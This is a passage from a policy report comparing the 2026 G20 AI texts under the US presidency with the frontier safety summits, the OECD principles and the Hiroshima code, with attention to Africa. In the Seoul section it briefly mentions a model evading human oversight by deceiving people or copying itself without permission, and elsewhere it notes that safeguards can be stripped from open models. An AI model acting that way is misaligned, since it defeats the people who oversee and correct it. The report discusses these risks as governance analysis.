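- **Adoption.** They should rely on existing regulators where they can, confine new rules to problems that existing law cannot handle, and consider what people lose when useful technology arrives late.

The American case for this approach is that medical regulators already understand patients and aviation regulators already understand aircraft, so each can judge AI in its own field better than a new AI agency could. That could suit a poor country, which can rarely afford another agency. It works less well where the existing regulators lack staff and expertise, or where one AI system causes problems in many fields.

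The agreed wording is milder than the American aim. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that members had backed rules for "demonstrated harms rather than hypothetical risks", but no such clause appears in the statement or the principles. The phrase is closer to what Huang told the meeting. The texts also do not forbid new oversight bodies. Gökkoyun's *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* (2026) reported that Kratsios said adopting the principles did not mean harmonising laws or standardising regulators.

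This looseness probably explains how countries with such different policies could sign. China's delegate, the vice commerce minister Jiang Chenghua, argued for open-source AI and for the UN as the main channel for setting standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). The European Commission's Henna Virkkunen pointed to dangers from rogue AI models and said, according to TechRepublic, that "it's not easy to agree among so many different countries".

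The Chapel Hill statement kept much of the 2025 agenda. It supports AI in health care, education and other public services, and asks governments to run pilots and measure the results before expanding them. It devotes a full section to skills, from apprenticeships to AI training for teachers. It also calls on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, which is similar to the Cape Town text's defence of each jurisdiction's right to regulate.

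The U.S. Department of Commerce's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) is a one-page pledge on skills, with a blank space for the signatory's name. Signatories promise to invest "on a voluntary basis" in training workers and to open up careers in new industries. The compact has the same weakness as the AI for Africa Initiative, since it sets no amount, number of trainees or deadline. American and South African officials disagreed about a great deal, but both chose voluntary promises that nobody can measure.

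The statement and the principles leave out the earlier idea that AI might widen the gap between countries. They do not mention Africa, the AI for Africa Initiative, UNESCO's facility, the United Nations, local languages or the digital divide. Both mention "fundamental freedoms", but neither mentions "human rights", which the Cape Town text invoked repeatedly. In its concept note, South Africa had named market concentration as a barrier for poor countries. The Chapel Hill ministers instead affirmed that consumers would choose the best models "through free market competition".

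The ministerial statement explicitly mentions developing countries only once, in a sentence about helping them run intellectual property systems. The last of the Carolina Principles does promote voluntary cooperation and capacity building to support "domestic technological capabilities". A future G20 presidency that wanted to revive the development framing could start from that line, though it would have to read a good deal into the wording.

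### Data localisation as a trade barrier

The statement conflicts most sharply with African policy in its section on supply chains, where ministers said they would seek to "identify and address" barriers to market access, including "unnecessary data localization mandates".

The G20 working group supported cross-border data flows before the United States took over the presidency. Its Cape Town statement, issued under South Africa's presidency, supported them subject to domestic law. The Chapel Hill text goes further by listing restrictions on these flows as an obstacle to remove.

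The scope of the statement depends on the word "unnecessary", which the ministers did not define. They also said that any action should respect privacy, data protection and applicable law. A government that makes hospitals keep patient records in the country could call the rule necessary for privacy. It would have more trouble defending a rule that kept ordinary business data in the country to create demand for local data centres, because such a rule is meant to favour the home market. Trade negotiators could cite the statement against both rules, although it cannot overturn either.

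### South Africa's exclusion and the Miami summit

South Africa very probably did not sign at Chapel Hill, although Lutnick called the meeting "a historic moment of unity" and TechRepublic wrote that all 20 G20 nations had signed. Trump had announced in November 2025 that South Africa would not be invited to the American-hosted meetings, and the Lowy Institute describes it as excluded from the 2026 proceedings. The signatories called themselves "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", which is consistent with some members being absent. The commerce department's announcement does not list the delegations, so it does not show whether the African Union took part.

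Neither year's AI text has the support of all G20 members. The United States and Argentina did not join the Johannesburg declaration, and South Africa took no part in the Chapel Hill statement. The Lowy Institute points out that excluding the previous host breaks the usual cooperation between successive presidencies. South Africa's exclusion also removed the government with the most reason to ask about progress on the AI for Africa Initiative.

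The dispute has little to do with AI. Trump has accused South Africa of supporting Hamas, growing close to Iran and allowing a genocide of white farmers. Naharnet's *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (2026) calls the genocide claim baseless. Trump also objected to how South Africa handed over the presidency.

The leaders' summit is scheduled for 14 and 15 December 2026 in Miami. The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026) reports that the United States left South Africa off the guest list and added Poland. ifeng's *所有国际组织都被拒之门外，特朗普为何把G20开成"闭门会"？* (2026) reports that the United States invited only sovereign states and left out the heads of the UN, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Applied strictly, that rule would also exclude the African Union and the European Union, although both are full members.

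Other governments have objected to South Africa's exclusion. China backed its continued participation after the United States left it out of a foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta, according to IANS's *China backs South Africa after US leaves it out of G20 ministerial* (2026). Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called for South Africa to attend the G20 summit in Miami.

South Africa's ambassador in Washington, Roelf Meyer, said in October that his government had moved on and was already talking to Britain, which will host the G20 in 2027 (Daily Maverick, *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub*, 2026). The African Union can continue the AI for Africa Initiative by itself, since it developed the plan. But the G20 has no staff to continue its part of the work, so whether the initiative is on next year's agenda will depend largely on Britain.

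## How the approach compares with the safety summits, the OECD and the Hiroshima process

When the task force first met in February 2025, governments were already negotiating over AI elsewhere. Britain had started a series of summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, mainly about frontier risk, the danger of severe or catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models through misuse or loss of human control. The OECD had adopted principles for AI. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had written a code of conduct for AI developers through the Hiroshima process, under Japan's presidency in 2023. None of the resulting texts is legally binding. They differ mostly in which harm they put first and who is supposed to address it.

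| Text | Main harm | Who must act | Main remedy | African participants | How promises are checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Catastrophic misuse or loss of control | Frontier developers, governments | Safety tests, shared science | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Further summits |
| Seoul, 2024 | The same, with specific "severe" risks | Frontier developers, safety institutes | Risk thresholds | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda (ministers' text only) | Companies publish their own safety frameworks |
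| Paris, 2025 | Unequal access, concentrated markets | Governments and funders | Public-interest AI, capacity building | Seven states and the African Union Commission | No set procedure |
| G20 task force and leaders, 2025 | Exclusion from AI's benefits | Governments, voluntary donors | Computing power, skills, data | South Africa, African Union, guests | No set procedure |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Unequal access | Governments and companies, voluntarily | Shared tools and guidelines | Twelve states | No set procedure |
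| OECD principles, revised 2024 | A broad range of harms | Governments, AI developers and users | Common principles | Egypt adhered in 2021 | Progress reports, country reviews |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Risks from advanced AI | Developers | Eleven actions | Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria as "friends" (October 2025) | Public self-reporting |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, not including South Africa, agreed that the most advanced general-purpose models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Their agreement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. It gives developers of these models a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. Governments promised to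 build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and to base policies on it. They also welcomed, in half a sentence, policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity, but none offered funding.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 was more specific. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work with companies to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without added safeguards. The texts collected in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) describe two such risks. A model might help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

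The ministers also included a full section on inclusivity in their statement, with promises on AI education, research with developing countries and fair sharing of benefits. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda joined the statement, but no African country was among the ten that issued the leaders' declaration with the EU the day before.

Sixteen companies made separate promises at Seoul, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. They also promised to publish frameworks on how they would measure those risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the signatories, along with companies from the Middle East and Asia. The promise to stop is, on paper, the most demanding commitment from any of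 the summits, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them.

The Paris summit in February 2025 had a different focus. The participants' main priorities, in the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), included reducing digital divides, avoiding market concentration and making AI sustainable. Founding members launched a platform for "public interest AI" to support projects in data, computing power, talent and finance. The statement had one short paragraph on safety. The signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul and promised more work on transparency and on risks to reliable information, but they did not mention the thresholds, although ministers had wanted proposals for them ready by then. Transformer's *Leaked*, which published a draft of the statement a few days earlier, reported that experts considered it a "wasted opportunity".

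Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa signed in Paris, as did the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not. South Africa thus endorsed an agenda of access and capacity building two weeks before its own task force first met, and 58 countries had already agreed on much of what the task force later said about computing power and skills. The task force's provisions on who owns data and who gets paid for it were more distinctive.

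The New Delhi summit of February 2026 moved further towards access and almost dropped frontier risk. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) does not use the words "safety" or "risk". Its section headed "Secure and Trusted AI" relies on "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy.

On access, the governments took note of a voluntary charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI, meant to widen the supply of basic AI resources, and of several voluntary platforms for sharing tools and examples. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The declaration continued the Paris agenda but has no equivalent to the more contentious part of South Africa's, the Cape Town language on local ownership and fair remuneration.

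That may be why so many governments could accept it. The ministry lists 90 countries, including the United States, Britain and China. Twelve are African: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania. South Africa, Nigeria and the African Union are not on the list, which is surprising because the text is so close to what they had supported in Paris.

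### The OECD principles and the Hiroshima code

Several of these texts derive from the OECD's AI principles. Under those principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, be robust and safe, and have someone accountable for it. The OECD also makes five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research, skills and international cooperation. It records that the G20's 2019 principles were "drawn from" this document. The OECD revised its text in May 2024 to account for generative AI, and now expects people to be able to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens undue harm. In Johannesburg, the leaders reaffirmed the G20's principles, which predate that revision, so the reaffirmation did not adopt the newer language.

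The OECD is largely a club of rich countries, but it was also one of the task force's knowledge partners and so had a part in its African agenda. Africa's part in the OECD's work is small, though. Egypt became the first African country to adhere to the principles in 2021, according to the OECD, which has since reviewed how well Egypt applies them. In 2024 the OECD joined forces with the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. Senegal was the only African country among the 44 members the OECD counted in the combined body.

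The Hiroshima code is narrower and more practical, because it addresses the organisations that build advanced AI. Its eleven actions include assessing risks, reporting incidents and sharing information. One is to prioritise systems that address problems in areas such as climate change, health and education, which is about the closest the code comes to the G20's development approach. The OECD has turned the actions into a questionnaire, the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and publishes the answers online.

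The first round of reporting under the Hiroshima process, in 2025, produced 25 reports. The OECD launched a simpler reporting framework on 28 May 2026 to attract smaller firms, and more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it (OECD 2026). By late November the OECD had posted 35 reports for 2026, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a South Korean preparatory school that had also filed in 2025. Mistral and Amazon had pledged but had no 2026 report on the list. No African organisation had filed in either year.

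OECD staff check these reports only lightly. They confirm that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD can remove an organisation that gave false information or acted against its own report, but nobody there looks for such cases, so a journalist, a rival or an employee would have to find them. This is still more than the G20 has. An outsider can compare OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 reports, but no similar record exists of what any government has given to the AI for Africa Initiative.

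Governments outside the G7 can support the Hiroshima process by joining its Friends Group. In October 2025 the group had 57 countries and the EU as members, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria were the only African members, and South Africa, Brazil and China had not joined. Membership had risen to 66 by March 2026, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026).

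### What the task force said about safety

The task force's work also covered safety. The G20 Chair's Statement calls for a "safe, secure, trustworthy" global AI landscape and risk-based policies, and it supports safe AI in public services. It also records a workshop on deepfakes, where some members considered how AI applications and social media platforms could watermark or label such material. This is the closest the statement comes to a safety request to the companies that build AI. An annex mentions a UNESCO toolkit on the need for rules that can adapt to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

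In Johannesburg the G20 leaders added "appropriate human oversight" to the matters that governments must address. Their list matches one in the Bletchley declaration almost word for word. The wording more likely came from the G20 than from Britain, because G20 leaders had already used nearly the same list in New Delhi in September 2023, two months before Bletchley.

The Bletchley and Seoul summits added consequences for developers that neither G20 text contains. The G20 set no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, did not ask anyone to test models for dangerous abilities, and gave frontier developers no duties. A company could follow everything the G20 texts say about safe and trustworthy AI without changing how it trains or releases a model.

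This omission is understandable because the body focused on development and South Africa has no frontier developer to regulate. But the G20 includes the United States and China, so it was one of the few forums where African governments could have raised the issue with both.

### The dispute over frontier risk

Some African researchers think their governments should have done so. Cecil Abungu, who founded the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group on AI safety, argued with colleagues in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that Global South countries cannot leave highly capable AI to the states where its developers are based.

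The case rests on poor countries' exposure to harm from AI. If someone used a model to make a dangerous pathogen, the outbreak would spread beyond the country that licensed the model and do the most damage where hospitals have few beds and laboratories are slow. An automated attack on banks or mobile-money services would hit hardest where few people are trained to repair the damage. Poor countries also have the least influence over the companies involved, because the companies are based elsewhere and most poor countries are not large customers.

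Critics of the safety forums reply that these forums have been run by and for the countries that already lead in AI. In a July 2026 statement to the United Nations, two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, said that "many summits and conversations about AI governance" had failed to deal with corporate power and the extraction of labour, minerals and data, which they consider the core issues. In the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), they say that American and Chinese companies control over 90% of AI data-centre capacity. The coalitions want public investment in computing power for the whole world and rules against corporate impunity.

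The complaint about exclusion is largely right for the early summits. Three of the 28 countries at Bletchley were African, and no African country joined the leaders' declaration in Seoul. The complaint that the summits neglected present harms is only partly right. Governments at Bletchley called bias, privacy and human rights "critically important", but nearly all the work they then planned was on frontier models.

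Another objection is that countries must be able to take part in the AI economy before they regulate it. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, made this argument at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, saying, "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning." Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, reported that other delegates from developing economies had similar worries. The argument is persuasive about licences and paperwork for a start-up in Ulaanbaatar or Kigali, but it has little force against the duties discussed at Seoul, which would fall on a few very large companies abroad. A country with no frontier developer gives up very little by asking for these duties, unless complying with them makes the models more expensive or delays their arrival.

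Samuel Segun, Rachel Adams and colleagues tried to reconcile the two positions in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025). They agreed that global safety debates had left out African views, but concluded that Africa needs its own safety institutions, including an African AI safety institute and a yearly forum under the African Union. The dangers they list include election deepfakes, lost jobs, and dependence on foreign data and computing power, so their idea of safety covers much of what the task force called development.

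### Whether the two agendas compete

Judging by the history of the summits, access and safety seem to compete for governments' attention. In New Delhi, governments wrote more about access and less about danger than at any of the other summits. Agendas have limited room, and a small ministry may have only one or two officials who can follow AI.

But the United States was also changing the agenda, along with developing countries. It stayed out of the Paris statement, which still had a paragraph on safety, and endorsed the New Delhi statement, which had none. When it held the G20 presidency, the Carolina Principles contained neither risk thresholds nor anything specific for Africa. Frontier safety and the development framing both became weaker under that presidency, which suggests that one does not grow only at the other's expense.

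Some measures would serve both development and safety. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but those refusals can fail in languages for which they had little training or test material. A good dataset in Yoruba or Amharic would therefore help make a model both useful and safe. The Seoul ministers recognised that safety tests must account for linguistic diversity, and Segun and colleagues proposed test sets in more than 25 African languages. Researchers could also use shared computing power in Africa to examine foreign models, if the developers gave them access.

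Open models are a harder case. The Paris and New Delhi texts both favour them, and the task force's statement describes open-source software as helpful to local AI. A university that can download a model can adapt it cheaply and keep it if the supplier raises its prices. But a malicious user can also download it and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. The obvious compromise is to keep most models open and restrict only those above a certain level of danger. That requires the thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul but left out in Paris, so on this point the development agenda depends on the success of the safety agenda.

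The United Nations has gone furthest in combining the two. In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the technology's opportunities and risks. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Its four themes included safe AI and "bridging AI divides" (Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*). The panel presented its annual report to the full meeting before the governments' speeches, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

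The panel may matter more than the Dialogue to a government without its own AI scientists. Zambian officials, for example, cannot test a frontier model, and they have reason to doubt assessments by its developer or the developer's government. A UN panel gives them evidence they helped to commission.

A shared agenda is still weak evidence of a shared policy. The recurring themes CADE identifies in the co-chairs' summary are divides, capacity, human rights, child protection and cooperation, but not catastrophic risk. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, saw the meeting as a rare opening as countries have fewer and fewer places to cooperate. The South Centre asked there for "financing & measurable progress" (*First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)), which the G20's promises to Africa had also lacked.

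Smaller forums still include some non-members. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, France included Kenya and Egypt among its partner countries at the 2026 G7 summit, in talks that covered AI infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The two African governments joined these discussions with the countries that host many of the leading AI developers, but they did so by invitation and have no permanent seat.

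By September 2026 leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America were raising both concerns themselves. At UN meetings in New York, they expressed worry about AI safety after several breaches and warned that AI could widen inequality. According to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report, 128 delegations brought up AI that year, up from five in 2022. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had too little part in writing. Her objection applies to safety standards, such as thresholds for dangerous models, as well as to rules about data.
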